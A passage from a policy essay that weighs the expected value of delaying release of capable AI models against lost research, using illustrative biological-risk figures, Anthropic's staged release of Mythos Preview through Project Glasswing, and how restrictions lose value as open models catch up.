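Even a short delay can be worth a lot if the harm is large enough. According to thezvi, Anthropic puts the chance of a catastrophe from a novel biological weapon at no more than about 0.2% a year, which thezvi considers too low even without AI. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert model without safeguards would add 0.1 percentage points a year. A four-month delay would then avoid about 0.033 points of risk, or 1 chance in 3,000. The Risk Report says that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 implies expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. If that damage is $300 billion, the delay would be worth about $10 billion. If the model would add only a hundredth as much risk,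 the delay would be worth about $100 million, and the loss of useful research could easily exceed that.

The delay is more useful if defenders act during it. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release while organisations in its Project Glasswing used the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical software. A software company can repair a flaw within days or weeks, so a few months could significantly reduce what an attacker can exploit. OpenAI's suggested defences in biology include better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and earlier detection of new pathogens. These take longer to build, and a single delay of a few months wouldn't be enough to complete them.

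The restriction hinders scientists for as long as it stays in place, while its benefit shrinks as other models catch up. Once people can download an equally capable model without safeguards, the restriction mainly deters those who lack the skill or equipment to run that model. A developer could then relax the restriction on its older model and keep a stricter one on its newest, provided it had tested the open model on the restricted work itself and not only on general benchmarks.
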